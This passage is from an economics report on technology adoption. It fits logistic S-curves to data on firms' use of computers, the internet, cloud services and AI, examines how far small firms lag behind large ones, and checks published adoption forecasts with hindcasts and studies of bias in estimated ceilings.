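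The trend varies by country. In Latvia the rate rose by 8.2 points to 40.1% for small firms and by 3.7 points to 83.4% for large firms, according to the Central Statistical Bureau of Latvia, so the gap narrowed in both percentage points and log-odds. In Cyprus the overall rate fell from 52.9% to 51.4%. These figures exclude firms with fewer than 10 employees because Eurostat's main series starts at 10. Data on these smaller firms is available for Germany, where 18% of them paid for cloud services in 2018, according to DBnomics' *Cloud computing services by size class of enterprise* (2025). The European curve for firms with 10 or more employees is at about 28% for that year.

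The gap has lasted for enterprise software. Forman and colleagues already counted ERP among the demanding projects they looked for in 2000. A quarter of a century later, 41% of small firms in the European Union and 89% of large ones use it, according to Politis' *Cyprus Close to EU Average in E-Business App Use*. The shares for customer relationship management software are 25% and 65%, as the Cyprus Mail (2026) reports. Some of this gap may never close, because a firm with 12 employees often has no separate departments for ERP to link, and an accounting package may be all it needs.

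### How many years small firms trailed

The lag between two size classes is the time between the larger class reaching a given adoption rate and the smaller class reaching the same rate. Few surveys run long enough to show both dates. If both classes follow logistic curves with a ceiling of 100%, the lag can be estimated from a single year:

lag = (log-odds in larger class − log-odds in smaller class) / speed

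In 2025, 84.7% of large European firms and 49.3% of small ones paid for cloud services, a gap of 1.74 in log-odds (1.71 against −0.03). Large firms' log-odds have risen by 0.23 a year, and at that rate they passed 49.3% about eight years ago. Small firms' log-odds have risen by 0.15 a year, and at that rate they will need almost twelve years to reach 84.7%. By the same calculation, medium firms are four to six years behind large ones.

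The table above covers internet access in only one year, so estimating the speed of adoption requires an assumption about when it began. The commercial internet was less than ten years old in 2000. If 1% of the largest plants were online nine years earlier, their log-odds rose from −4.60 to 2.92, a speed of 0.84 a year. Plants with 10 to 19 employees were 2.32 behind in log-odds, or about 2.8 years at that speed. If the largest plants reached 1% only six years earlier, their speed was higher and the lag was less than two years. Even plants with one to four employees were at most about 3.6 years behind.

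The estimate for computers in small firms uses the same method and assumes that 1% of firms with five or more employees had a computer in 1981, when affordable desktop machines were just appearing. The speed for workers' PC use is the average of the national series from 1984 to 1997.

| Technology and year | Smaller class | Larger class | Gap in log-odds | Speed (per year) | Lag (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
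| Any business use of a computer, US firms, 1998 | 70.8% (0–4 employees) | 88.5% (5–499) | 1.15 | 0.39 | 3 |
| Internet access, US manufacturing plants, 2000 | 64.7% (10–19) | 94.9% (500 or more) | 2.32 | 0.84–1.25 | 2–3 |
| Workers regularly using a PC at work, US, 1999 | 30.6% (under 25) | 45.1% (100 or more) | 0.62 | 0.09 | 7 |
| Computer-aided design, US manufacturing plants, 1988 | 34.1% (20–99) | 86.1% (500 or more) | 2.48 | 0.17 | 15 |
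| Paid cloud services, EU firms, 2025 | 49.3% (10–49) | 84.7% (250 or more) | 1.74 | 0.15–0.23 | 8–12 |

The figures are rough, and the size classes do not match. The computer row compares tiny firms with all other small businesses, so the lag behind large companies was probably longer. The 15 years for CAD is the time small plants would have needed to reach 86% at their 1988 to 1993 pace. Large plants almost certainly reached 34% less than 15 years before small ones did, because few plants of any size had CAD in 1973.

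Still, the table shows that a gap in percentage points is a poor guide to the length of a lag. Internet access had a gap of 30 points and a lag of two to three years. PC use by workers had half that gap but a lag of about seven years, because it spread at about a tenth of the speed. Changing the ceiling for PC use to 60% leaves the lag at about seven years, since the gap and the speed both grow. In the BTOS, the gap in AI use between firms with 10 to 19 employees and those with 250 or more is 0.88 in log-odds, smaller than most of the gaps in the table.

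The calculation also assumes that small firms will eventually reach the large firms' rate of 84.7%. The ceiling for cloud services among small European firms could be lower, perhaps 60%, if many of them have no use for anything beyond a laptop. With a 60% ceiling, the rates for 2023 and 2025 imply 60% adoption in 2035, compared with 81% if the ceiling is 100%. Small firms would then never catch up with large ones, so the twelve-year lag would be meaningless.

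### Why access spreads faster than redesign

Connecting to the internet was cheap, and the benefits were similar for nearly every business. Forman and colleagues attribute the slow spread of enhancement to co-invention, the work of adapting a general technology to a particular business. A company that wanted to take orders online had to deal with security and privacy, connect the website to its other systems and usually change its procedures. Both the costs and the benefits varied widely between firms. Factory owners had faced a similar choice between fitting one large electric motor and rearranging the whole factory.

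Much of this cost is fixed, so, as in the threshold model, it weighs more heavily on small firms. *Noncapital Investment Costs and the Adoption of CAD and CNC*, a study of American metalworking, examined whether large plants adopted first because they could spread these costs over more output. It also considered explanations based on learning, risk and the replacement of old equipment. It found that plant size mattered, but that being part of a bigger firm made no difference once plant size was taken into account. Dunne, by contrast, found that plants belonging to firms with several plants were more likely to adopt, even among plants of similar size.

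Skills also affect adoption. In 2024, 73% of large businesses in the European Union trained staff in computing and communications technology, compared with 21% of small and medium-sized ones (Eurostat, 2025). In *Digital technology diffusion in the age of AI*, Calvino, Costa and Haerle (2026) studied firms in 15 countries and found that education, computing skills and earlier digital investment all help firms adopt advanced technologies, which tend to build on simpler ones. A small firm that put off cloud services or a customer database may therefore be slow to adopt whatever depends on them. Calvino and colleagues also found that industry does not explain large firms' lead in adoption. Buckley and Montes agree that a gap remains within most industries, but they think that differences in industry and occupation explain much of the total gap.

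A survey's threshold for use determines which of these two processes its curve follows. In the 1988 factory survey, 60.9% of plants with 20 to 99 employees and 93.7% of those with 500 or more used at least one of the 17 technologies, a gap of 33 points. When the same plants had to use at least five to count, the rates were 13.2% and 79.4%, a gap of 66 points.

The threshold for counting a firm as an adopter also affects how quickly measured adoption rises. If buying a single product is enough, the curve rises quickly and small firms follow closely behind large ones. Adoption takes longer when firms must reorganize some of their work, and some small firms will sensibly never do so. The BTOS question on AI has a low threshold, so computer ownership and internet access are closer matches for it than ERP or CAD. A forecast of how many small firms will rebuild their scheduling, billing or customer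 service around AI should start from the slower spread of ERP and CAD.

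## Fitting a curve and borrowing its speed from a past technology

Speeds in the past cases range from about 0.09 a year, for computer use by workers, to about 1, for internet access in factories. A forecaster of AI adoption can borrow one of these speeds or estimate one from AI's own record, which covers only three years. If AI keeps spreading at its recent speed, about 80% of American firms will use it by late 2031. If it slows to the speed at which electric power or office computers spread, between 33% and 37% will use it by then.

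### Fitting a line to the AI series

The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a series in which the question and the population stay the same throughout.
2. Choose a ceiling, K, and convert each adoption rate F to ln[F/(K − F)]. With a ceiling of 100%, these are the log-odds.
3. Fit a straight line to the converted values against time in years. Its slope is the speed, b.
4. Extend the line to the date of the forecast and read off its value, x.
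5. Convert x back to an adoption rate with F = K/(1 + exp(−x)).

The best American series for this is the BTOS rate of AI use in any business function, up to when the survey adopted the term "Super Intelligence". Kent Applied lists its 24 readings, from 17.3% for the two weeks to 16 November 2025 to 24.6% for the two weeks to 4 October 2026. With a ceiling of 100%, the log-odds are ln(0.173/0.827) = −1.56 at the start and ln(0.246/0.754) = −1.12 at the end. They rose by 0.44 in 322 days, or 0.88 years, so the speed is 0.44/0.88 = 0.50 a year. Five more years at that speed would add 2.5, bringing the log-odds to 1.4 and adoption to 80%.

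Two readings are enough for a first estimate, but a survey error in either one changes the slope. A least-squares line through all 24 readings also has a speed of 0.50. It passes through 23.9% on 4 October instead of 24.6% and reaches 79% five years later. The readings typically lie about 0.45 percentage points from this line. With 20,000 responses per survey, sampling error alone would put them about 0.3 points off, and differences between the six panels add to that.

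The line does not show, however, that the speed increased. Across the four averages over complete cycles of six surveys, the speed from one average to the next rose from 0.30 a year to 0.51 and then 0.64. Starting from 24.6%, a speed of 0.30 leads to 59% after five years, and a speed of 0.64 leads to 89%. A forecaster who fitted the curve in April 2026 would therefore have expected far fewer users in 2031 than one who fitted it in October.

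The older BTOS question extends the record to three years and gives a similar speed. In *AI and Employment*, Tabarrok (2026) reports a rate of 3.7% for September 2023 and about 10% for late 2025, a speed of about 0.53. Allen reports that the rate grew by 68%, or 3.9 points, in the year to September 2025, which implies a rise from about 5.7% to 9.6% and a speed of 0.56.

Firms' own plans can be used to check short-term forecasts. Goldschlag found that businesses asked about the next six months under the old question correctly anticipated the faster growth of early 2025. In November 2025, businesses' answers implied a rise of about four points in six months. A line starting at 17.3% with a speed of 0.50 also rises by four points over that period. The actual rate in mid-May 2026 was 20.6%, a rise of 3.3 points, so both forecasts were slightly too high.

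### Why early data cannot reveal the ceiling

All these calculations assume that every firm will eventually use AI. Curves with lower ceilings fit the two readings, 17.3% and 24.6%, just as well, because the forecaster can always choose a speed that makes the curve pass through both.

| Assumed ceiling (%) | Speed (per year) | October 2027 (%) | October 2028 (%) | October 2031 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
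| 40 | 0.84 | 31 | 36 | 40 |
| 60 | 0.61 | 34 | 42 | 56 |
| 80 | 0.54 | 35 | 45 | 69 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 35 | 47 | 80 |

With a ceiling of 40%, forecast adoption in 2031 is 39.6%, half the forecast with a ceiling of 100%. Least-squares fits to the 24 readings are almost equally close with either ceiling, with a typical error of 0.50 points for the 40% ceiling and 0.45 for the 100% ceiling.

The equation for logistic growth explains why. Since dF/dt = bF(1 − F/K), adoption grows each year by the proportion

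(dF/dt)/F = b(1 − F/K)

Over the 24 surveys, this proportional growth averaged about 0.40 a year, at an average adoption rate of about 21%. A speed of 0.50 with a ceiling of 100% gives 0.50 × (1 − 0.21) = 0.40, and a speed of 0.84 with a ceiling of 40% gives 0.84 × (1 − 0.21/0.40), which is also 0.40. Early data therefore determine the value of b × (1 − adoption rate/K), but not the speed b and the ceiling K separately.

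The two curves differ only in how quickly proportional growth slows. Between November 2025 and October 2026, proportional growth should have fallen from 0.42 to 0.38 with the 100% ceiling, and from 0.48 to 0.32 with the 40% ceiling. Instead, it rose from 0.24 between the first two cycle averages to 0.50 between the last two. This is some evidence against a ceiling as low as 40%, and also against any fixed ceiling, since proportional growth on a logistic curve can only fall. AI products improved during the year, and better products can raise both the speed and the ceiling.

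Slowdowns can mislead in the same way. Allen reports that growth under the old question slowed in the second quarter of 2025. Someone fitting a curve that summer might have concluded that adoption was nearing a ceiling. A year later, adoption measured with the new question was growing faster than at any time since that question was introduced.

More data will distinguish some curves sooner than others. By October 2027, the curves that level off at 40% and 100% will be more than three points apart, a gap that is easy to detect with six surveys. The 80% and 100% curves will be only half a point apart then, and about two points apart a year later. Before about 2029, forecasters will not be able to tell from the curve whether a fifth of firms will never adopt AI.

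Until then, the evidence for a ceiling has to come from elsewhere. Some groups of firms are already at about 40%. Willison shows that 40.7% of firms with 250 or more employees used AI in the surveys to October 2026. The Census Bureau reports that 39.7% of businesses in the information sector, which includes software and publishing, used AI in May, and about 42% expected to be using it within six months. Among retailers, about 14% used AI and 17% expected to. But large firms are fewer than 1% of all firms, so a national ceiling of 40% remains possible if most shops, builders and restaurants never find a use for AI.

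The bureau's latest AI supplement to the survey also asks businesses without AI why they don't use it. Subtracting the share of firms that think AI has no application in their business from 100% gives a rough upper limit for the ceiling in each size class. If 30% of small firms gave that answer, a sensible first guess for their ceiling would be 70%. The answers can change quickly, though, since a business owner in 2023 could not have known what the products of 2026 would do.

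### Borrowing a speed from a past technology

To borrow a speed, a forecaster keeps the AI line's starting point and replaces its slope with that of a past technology. Goldschlag cites figures for two past cases. Motors running on purchased electricity rose from 9% of manufacturing horsepower in 1909 to 53% in 1929. The log-odds rose by 2.43 in those 20 years, from −2.31 to 0.12, so the speed is 0.12 a year. Electric motors of all kinds, including those running on a factory's own power, rose from 25% to 78% over the same years, which gives the same speed. The share of employed adults using a computer at work rose from 24.6% in 1984 to 49.8% in 1997, a speed of 0.09 a year.

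If AI spreads as fast as electricity did, the log-odds of adoption rise from −1.12 to −0.51 in five years, and the adoption rate goes from 24.6% to 37%. If it spreads as fast as computers did, the rate reaches 33%. The table below adds speeds from the other past cases, all with a ceiling of 100%.

| Past case | What the rate counts | Speed (per year) | AI adoption after five years (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
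| Computer use at work, US, 1984–1997 | Workers | 0.09 | 33 |
| Electric power, US factories, 1909–1929 | Horsepower | 0.12 | 37 |
| Paid cloud services, EU, 2014–2025 | Firms with 10 or more employees | 0.15 | 41 |
| Computer-aided design, US, 1988–1993 | Factories in five industries | 0.17 | 43 |
| Electric power, North Carolina, 1905–1926 | Cotton mills | 0.22 | 49 |
| Any business use of a computer, US, to 1998 | Firms with 5 to 499 employees | 0.39 | 70 |
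| Internet access, US, to 2000 | Factories with 500 or more employees | 0.84 or more | 96 or more |

The last two speeds are less certain than the others because they depend on an assumed date when 1% of firms or factories had the technology.

Much of the difference in speed comes from what each series measures. The horsepower and worker series rise slowly because they measure depth of use together with adoption, whereas the BTOS counts a firm as soon as it uses AI in any one business function. A forecaster who applies either speed to the BTOS rate implicitly assumes that firms will start using AI no faster than they once expanded their use of earlier technologies.

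Computers in small firms and internet access are the past cases closest to the BTOS in what is counted. Both spread about as fast as AI or faster, and their speeds give forecasts of 70% or more. The gap between 33% and 80% therefore comes more from the choice of unit than from any difference between AI and earlier technologies. The low forecasts are more useful for a different question, such as what share of workers or tasks in small firms will involve AI.

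A borrowed speed also has to be used with the ceiling it was estimated with. Computer use at work fits a ceiling of 60% better than one of 100%, and its estimated speed from 1984 to 1997 is 0.15 with the 60% ceiling and 0.09 with the 100% ceiling. If AI follows a curve with a speed of 0.15 and a ceiling of 60%, it reaches 36% after five years, close to the 33% above. Combining the 0.15 speed with a ceiling of 100% would give 41%. All three forecasts use the same data on computer use.

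In October 1984, 24.6% of workers used computers at work, and by coincidence the same share of firms used AI in early October 2026. A forecaster can therefore use the later computer figures as a forecast without fitting a curve. Computer use at work was 37% five years later and about 50% after thirteen. The five-year figure is four percentage points above the forecast from the fitted speed, because computers spread faster in the late 1980s than in the 1990s. Even when a past technology gives the right long-run forecast, its average speed can be wrong for the next few years.

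### Published forecasts and how they are faring

The best-documented forecasts of this kind come from OECD economists, who needed an adoption rate to estimate how much AI would raise productivity. *Miracle or Myth?* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2024) calculates an industry's productivity gain over ten years by multiplying the gain on tasks that use AI by the share of tasks AI could help with and the share of firms that adopt it. It sets the gain on tasks at 30%. In an industry where AI could help with half the tasks, 23% adoption gives a total gain of 3.5%, and 40% adoption gives 6%. Any error in the adoption forecast therefore causes a proportional error in the productivity forecast.

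The paper's two scenarios put AI adoption among American firms at 23% and 40% in ten years' time. Filippucci and colleagues took these figures from the levels that earlier technologies reached ten years after what they call a user-friendly breakthrough. Electricity had reached 23% by then, and computers and the internet 40%. They did not fit a curve to AI data, and had little to fit. The official AI adoption rates available at the time were between 5% and 15% in most countries, according to their summary of the paper.

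A year later, *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2025) started from each country's current adoption rate and took the speed of adoption, rather than its level, from past technologies. It used electricity as the slow case, computers and the internet as the medium case and mobile phones as the fast case. It forecast that 30% to about 60% of firms in the United States, Canada, Britain and Germany would use AI in 2034, and 15% to 50% in France, Italy and Japan.

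*AI Meets Trade* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2026) extended this to 76 countries and explained the assumptions in more detail. It used a logistic curve with a ceiling of 80% and put the US adoption rate at about 6% in 2024. In the fast case, the rate rises by 57 percentage points by 2034, which implies a speed of about 0.38 a year. In the slow case, it reaches 30% in 2034, which implies a speed of about 0.20 a year.

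This method uses the same curve for every country, shifted earlier or later in time. Chile starts at about 1% and gains only 28 points in the fast case, so the gap between the two countries grows from 5 points to 34, even though Chile stays about five years behind throughout.

The OECD's adoption rate is narrower than the current BTOS rate. It counts firms that use AI in core business functions, and for the United States it relies on the old BTOS question about producing goods or services. It leaves out firms with fewer than 10 employees, because most European surveys do. The OECD averages the result with a prediction from a statistical model that uses national income, research spending, education and digital infrastructure. The starting level of 6% is therefore partly an estimate, and the paper also gives a rate of about 4% for American firms. Starting from 4% would lower the 2034 forecast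 from 63% to 56% in the fast case and from 30% to 22% in the slow one.

These forecasts are hard to check exactly because the bureau stopped asking its old question in the autumn of 2025, when about 10% of firms answered yes. The change of question raised the log-odds by about 0.56. Subtracting that from the log-odds of the latest figure, 24.6%, gives roughly 16% for October 2026 on the old definition. Counted from the middle of 2024, the OECD's fast case would be at about 13% in October 2026 and its slow case at about 9%.

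American firms are thus ahead of even the fast case, unless the share using AI in production has grown more slowly than the share using it elsewhere. *AI Meets Trade* notes that official adoption rates rose by about 50% between 2024 and 2025 in both the United States and the European Union, and that continuing on such a path would lead to about 60% in ten years. The paper still concentrates on the medium case, because it expects that using AI in core functions will require large investments in data, skills and new ways of working. This reasoning is reasonable for how deeply firms will use AI, but weaker for how many will report using it in a survey.

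The adoption scenarios in *Miracle or Myth?*, 23% and 40% by 2034, look too low on the same evidence. If the old-definition rate is now about 16% and its log-odds keep rising by 0.5 a year, it will pass 23% in the autumn of 2027 and 40% in the spring of 2029. The broader BTOS rate already passed 23% in August 2026, but this doesn't mean the lower scenario has come true, because that rate uses a different definition.

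The OECD took its electricity and computer curves from Goldman Sachs. In *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth* (2023), the bank's economists Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani observed that productivity growth picked up about 20 years after the electric motor and the personal computer appeared, when roughly half of American businesses had adopted them. If AI took as long, counting from the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, it would reach half of American businesses in 2042. At the current speed, half will use it by about the end of 2028.

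However, the comparison understates how quickly past technologies reached businesses. Electric motors supplied 53% of factory horsepower in 1919, and 53.5% of workers used a computer at work in 2001, twenty years after the IBM PC. The "half of businesses" in the Goldman Sachs report therefore appears to refer to half of horsepower for electric motors and half of workers for computers. By 1998, three-quarters of firms with fewer than 500 employees already had a computer. If productivity depends on how extensively firms use a technology, AI could reach half of all firms long before it has a comparable effect on productivity.

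An earlier forecast, the McKinsey Global Institute's *Notes from the AI Frontier* (2018), simulated adoption along S-shaped curves. It estimated that by 2030 about 70% of companies worldwide would use at least one of five kinds of AI, including computer vision and virtual assistants. It was published four years before ChatGPT's release.

The forecast's accuracy depends on the survey. In McKinsey's own 2026 survey, which Benaich describes, nearly nine in ten respondents said their organization regularly used AI, so the forecast came true early. Yotzov and colleagues found that 69% of firms in four countries use AI, almost exactly the forecast rate, four years early. For the forecast to hold in the BTOS, the share of American firms using AI would have to rise from 24.6% to 70% by the end of 2030, which requires a speed of 0.46 and a ceiling close to 100%. With a ceiling of 80%, the curve that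 fits the current data reaches only 65%. Small firms count far more in the BTOS than in the other two surveys, and a forecast for "companies" is of little use for predicting their adoption unless it specifies how they are weighted.

### Choosing the starting year

A forecaster who borrows an adoption level from a past technology, instead of its speed, has to decide when each technology began. The chart in the OECD's *Miracle or Myth?* counts years from the development of the electric motor, the introduction of the IBM PC in 1981 and the launch of ChatGPT. Its data cover electricity from 1900 to 1919, computers from 1984 to 2003 and the internet from 1997 to 2007.

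The 40% for computers appears to come from data on the share of workers who used one. Interpolating between 37% in 1989 and 49.8% in 1997 gives 40% for 1991, ten years after the IBM PC came out. Counting ten years from 1977, when the first mass-market personal computers went on sale, gives about 32%, and counting from 1984, the year of the first data, gives about 45%. Moving the starting date by seven years changes the forecast for AI by 13 points.

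The electricity estimate is even more sensitive to the choice of start date. Motors supplied 25% of national horsepower in 1909, so a level of 23% after ten years fits only if the count starts in about 1899. But American factories had been using electric motors since about 1883, and ten years after that, motors still supplied less than 5% of horsepower. Counting from 1883 would have put the OECD's lower scenario below the level that AI had already reached in 2024.

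The starting year for AI is equally debatable. In October 2026, almost four years after the launch of ChatGPT, 24.6% of firms used AI. About 27% of workers used computers four years after the IBM PC, so AI seems to be following the computer curve almost exactly, which gives a forecast of 40% in late 2032. But if modern AI began in 2012, when neural networks won a major image recognition contest by a wide margin, it had reached less than 4% of firms after eleven years, which would suggest very slow adoption.

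The match with computers is also misleading, because the computer curve did not start near zero. Extending the worker series backwards gives about 19% in 1981, since many office staff already used terminals connected to a mainframe. AI went from about 4% to 25% in the time that computer use went from about 19% to 27%, so the two reached similar levels after the same number of years even though AI was spreading much faster.

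Borrowing a speed avoids this problem, because changing the starting year shifts a logistic curve along the time axis without changing its slope. But the forecaster still has to choose which years of the past technology to measure. The log-odds of computer use rose by 0.12 a year from 1984 to 1989 and by 0.07 a year from 1989 to 1997. Starting from AI use today, the faster speed gives 37% in five years and the slower gives 32%. This difference is much smaller than the one caused by moving the starting year.

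For small firms, the date each business opened also matters. JPMorganChase's *Understanding AI Use by Small Businesses* counts a firm as an adopter if it has ever paid for an AI service. Among businesses founded in 2025, 10% had done so within six months. Those founded in 2019 took more than six years to reach 10%, but ChatGPT did not exist for almost four of those years. Counted from ChatGPT's launch, the older firms took about three years, which is roughly six times as long as the 2025 group rather than more than twelve times. A curve that starts at the founding date would attribute to firm age a delay that came mostly from the lack of useful AI services to buy.

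## Checking how well diffusion forecasts have done

A hindcast tests a forecasting method by fitting it to the early part of a technology's known history, forecasting the rest and comparing the result with what happened. In such tests, estimating an S-curve's ceiling from early data usually makes it too low, while assuming that everybody will adopt often leads to forecasts that are too high. Forecasts based on the curves of earlier products have typically missed yearly sales by about 50% or more. Firms' own plans have predicted AI use fairly well, but only six months ahead.

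### Hybrid corn

Griliches's hybrid corn curves fit closely, but he had records up to 1956, and a forecaster in 1946 would have had ten fewer years of data. According to the US Department of Agriculture, hybrid seed covered about 0.1% of American corn land in 1933 and about 70% by 1946. A logistic curve through those two points, with a ceiling of 100%, has a speed of 0.60 a year and reaches 96% in 1950. The actual share was 96.3% ten years later, in 1960.

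The forecast for 1960, almost exactly 100%, is less than four percentage points too high. Errors in percentage points are always small near the top of an S-curve, so a forecaster should also check the timing, which is off by about ten years here. The timing is probably off mainly because the national total combines regions that started at different dates, and the last of them stretched out the end of the curve. A national curve for AI that combines large and small firms could mislead in the same way.

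The speed of adoption also changed because of events that nobody fitting a curve in 1933 could have included. The economic historian Sutch attributes the second wave to the droughts of 1934 and 1936, and the continued spread after that to better varieties.

Dixon (1980), in *Hybrid Corn Revisited*, re-examined the spread of hybrid corn with later data and better estimation methods, comparing several measures of the speed of diffusion and reassessing how far profitability explains the differences between states. Griliches published a reply the same year (listed in the bibliography of Diamond (2004), *Zvi Griliches's Contributions to the Economics of Technology and Growth*). Their exchange was about what explains the speed of a spread that was already complete, so it does not show how large a forecaster's errors would have been halfway through.

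### Running a hindcast

Computer use at work stood at 24.6% in October 1984, 37% in October 1989, 49.8% in October 1997 and 53.5% in September 2001. Suppose a forecaster in late 1989 knows only the first two figures and assumes a ceiling of 100%. The log-odds rose from −1.12 to −0.53 in five years, or 0.118 a year. Eight more years at that speed add 0.94, which gives log-odds of 0.41 and a forecast of 60.1% for 1997. That is about 10 points too high.

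The simplest benchmark for judging an error is a forecast of no change, which here would have been 37%, or 12.8 points too low. The table repeats the test for other series from earlier sections, always with the line fitted to two readings and a ceiling of 100%.

| Series | Readings used | Forecast for | Forecast (%) | Actual (%) | Error (points) | Error if no change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
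| Computer use at work, US workers | 1984, 1989 | 1997 | 60.1 | 49.8 | +10.3 | −12.8 |
| Computer use at work, US workers | 1984, 1989 | 2001 | 70.5 | 53.5 | +17.0 | −16.5 |
| Electric share of US factory horsepower | 1899, 1909 | 1929 | 93 or more | 78 | +15 or more | −53 |
| Electric share of US factory horsepower | 1909, 1919 | 1929 | 79 | 78 | +1 | −25 |
| Paid cloud services, EU firms | 2014, 2023 | 2025 | 52.7 | 52.7 | 0 | −7.4 |
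| AI use, US firms (BTOS) | First two six-survey averages | Fourth average, to October 2026 | 21.0 | 23.3 | −2.3 | −4.4 |

The curve beats the no-change forecast in every row except the second, where its computer forecast for 2001 is too high by as much as the no-change forecast is too low. In the two electricity forecasts for 1929, ten more years of data cut the error from at least 15 points to one. The cloud forecast looks perfect, but it covers only two years and starts from a nine-year record.

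The computer forecasts were too high because they assumed too high a ceiling. By 1997, a forecaster could have estimated the ceiling from the data. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 55.5% passes exactly through the readings for 1984, 1989 and 1997 and gives 52.6% for 2001, less than one point below the actual 53.5%. With a ceiling of 100%, a logistic curve through the 1984 and 1997 readings gives 58.1%, which is 4.6 points too high.

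A hindcast is a fair test only if the forecaster sets the rules before looking at the later data. For example, choosing a 60% ceiling for the 1989 forecast because computer use is known to have slowed afterwards would make the method look much more accurate than it could have been at the time. Running the test from several starting dates, as with electricity, also helps, because a forecast from a single date may do well by luck.

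### Why estimated ceilings come out too low

Marketing researchers ran into this problem early, because companies wanted to know the eventual market for a new product within a few years of its launch. Heeler and Hustad (1980), in *Problems in Predicting New Product Growth for Consumer Durables*, applied the Bass model to sales in several countries. The model's estimates were unstable when data were limited, and it consistently predicted too early a peak in first purchases. Underestimating the ceiling has this effect, because a curve grows fastest about halfway to its ceiling.

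*Bias and systematic change in the parameter estimates of macro-level diffusion models* (Van den Bulte and Lilien, 1997) is the standard account of the problem. Van den Bulte and Lilien noticed that the estimated ceiling in published studies was often close to the number of adopters in the last period observed, regardless of when the data ended. They then fitted the Bass model to twelve innovations, adding later observations step by step. On average, when observed adoption rose by 10%, the estimated ceiling rose by about 5% and the imitation coefficient, q, fell by about 10%. For example, if adoption grew from 30% to 33%, an estimated ceiling of 50% would rise to about 52.5%.

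Van den Bulte and Lilien found shifts of about the same size in simulated data that followed the Bass model exactly apart from random noise, so the shifts don't necessarily mean that the model was wrong for those products. In conditions typical of marketing, the estimated ceiling could be 20% too low and q 30% too high. The bias was worse with noisier data, with fewer observations and when adoption was further from its true ceiling.

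They traced it to ill-conditioning, meaning that the data contain too little information for the number of quantities being estimated. Proportional growth falls in a straight line as adoption rises and reaches zero at the ceiling, so estimating the ceiling means extending that line to zero. For example, a technology with a speed of 0.5 and a ceiling of 100% has proportional growth of 0.475 a year at 5% adoption and 0.45 at 10%. If an error in the data turns the second figure into 0.43, the line reaches zero at 58%. An equal error the other way, to 0.47, puts the ceiling at 480%. A forecaster will reject a ceiling of 480%, since a share cannot exceed 100%, but may well believe one of 58%.

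The computer series behaves as Van den Bulte and Lilien describe. Replacing the 1984 reading with the 2001 reading raises the fitted ceiling from 55.5% to about 59% and lowers the fitted speed from 0.18 to 0.14. The forecast based on the earlier ceiling was good four years ahead, but it would have become steadily worse after that.

Making the curve more flexible does not help much. When Van den Bulte and Lilien added parameters to the curves for six innovations, the estimates shifted more as data arrived. *The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates* (2002) compared the Bass model with a more general curve that contains it as a special case. The general curve forecast better one period ahead, but its advantage shrank at two and three periods. Meade and Islam's *Technological Forecasting* (1998) covers how to choose a curve, how stable that choice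 is, and whether to combine several models.

In an Oxford doctoral thesis, *A brief exploration of S-curves*, Wagenvoort (2026) measured how long estimates of the adoption ceiling stay biased. Wagenvoort simulated 10,000 technologies with the same logistic curve and different random noise, cut each record off at various stages and estimated the ceiling from the data up to that point. When adoption had reached 5% of its true ceiling, the median estimate was 40% of the true value, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 20% to 55%. At that stage, the median forecast put the halfway point seven years away, when it was actually ten. The bias faded only once adoption had reached 30 to 40% of the ceiling. Estimates of the speed of adoption were about right at every stage.

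Those results come from fitting a straight line to the log-odds, using whichever ceiling makes the line fit best. Fitting the S-curve directly to the adoption rates gave a median ceiling estimate of 0.7 times the true value, which looks better, but the middle half of the estimates ranged from 0.2 to 20 times the true value. A few extremely large ceiling estimates made the average forecast far too high, while the typical forecast was still too low.

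Wagenvoort also developed a correction for the estimated ceiling. The forecaster estimates the speed and noise from the real data, simulates many technologies with the same speed and noise and a known ceiling, and fits curves to them to find the typical ratio of estimated to true ceiling at each stage. The forecaster then finds the stage that best matches the real data and divides the estimated ceiling by the ratio for that stage. For example, if the estimate is 30% and the ratio is 0.4, the corrected ceiling is 75%. In simulations at the 5% stage, the median corrected estimate was close to the true ceiling, and the middle half of the estimates fell between 0.6 and 1.25 times the true value.

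The correction works less well with noisy data, and it assumes that adoption follows a logistic curve with a fixed ceiling. That assumption is doubtful for AI in firms, because better products can raise the ceiling.

### Forecasts for 120 technologies

Simulations show what goes wrong in forecasts even when the S-curve is the correct model. Real technologies follow the curve less neatly, so Wagenvoort, with François Lafond, J. Doyne Farmer and Joel Dyer, also ran hindcasts on 120 technologies, some with records more than a century long. Their Bayesian method began with a range of plausible speeds and ceilings, based partly on past technologies, and narrowed it as data on the new technology came in. The result is a set of probabilities for each future year instead of a single line.

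The forecasts used a slightly lopsided S-curve that grows fastest at about 46% of its ceiling, compared with 50% for the logistic. When forecasts started from 5% of the ceiling, this curve had smaller errors than the logistic at every horizon. The Gompertz curve, which grows fastest at 37%, was a little more accurate at short horizons but much worse at long ones, because its forecasts were systematically too low. The Bass model performed poorly. The researchers chose the lopsided shape using the complete histories, which gave it a small advantage that a real forecaster would not have had.

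Even with the best curve, forecasts made at 5% of the ceiling were typically only within a factor of two of what happened. That is impressive for energy production decades ahead but less useful for a share of firms, because a forecast of 40% would be compatible with anything from 20% to 80%. Errors were much smaller for forecasts made at 25% or 50% of the ceiling. AI use among American firms has passed 25% of its ceiling if that ceiling is below about 98%, and it has passed 60% if the ceiling is 40%.

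Knowing the ceiling doesn't remove the error in timing. In another test, Wagenvoort gave the method each technology's actual ceiling and used it to forecast only when adoption would reach certain fractions of that ceiling. The table shows the median error in years, with a plus sign where the forecast date was too late.

| Data available up to | Technologies tested | 25% of ceiling | 50% of ceiling | 75% of ceiling | 90% of ceiling |
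|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% of ceiling | 56 | +4.7 | +7.9 | +12.0 | +12.1 |
| 10% of ceiling | 86 | +1.1 | +1.6 | +3.3 | +6.0 |

Every median is late, so most of these technologies later grew faster than their early records implied. The forecasts in the hybrid corn and computer examples were early instead, partly because they assumed a ceiling of 100%, while Wagenvoort's method used the true ceiling.

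The method did worst where outside events intervened. In 1974 nuclear power was growing fast, and a forecast made then would have put its useful energy output in 2024 at about 11,000 terawatt-hours, more than four times the actual figure of about 2,500. The forecast's data predated the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima and the regulation that followed. Actual output still fell within the method's 95% range, near its lower end. A forecast from 1984, when growth had visibly slowed, came reasonably close.

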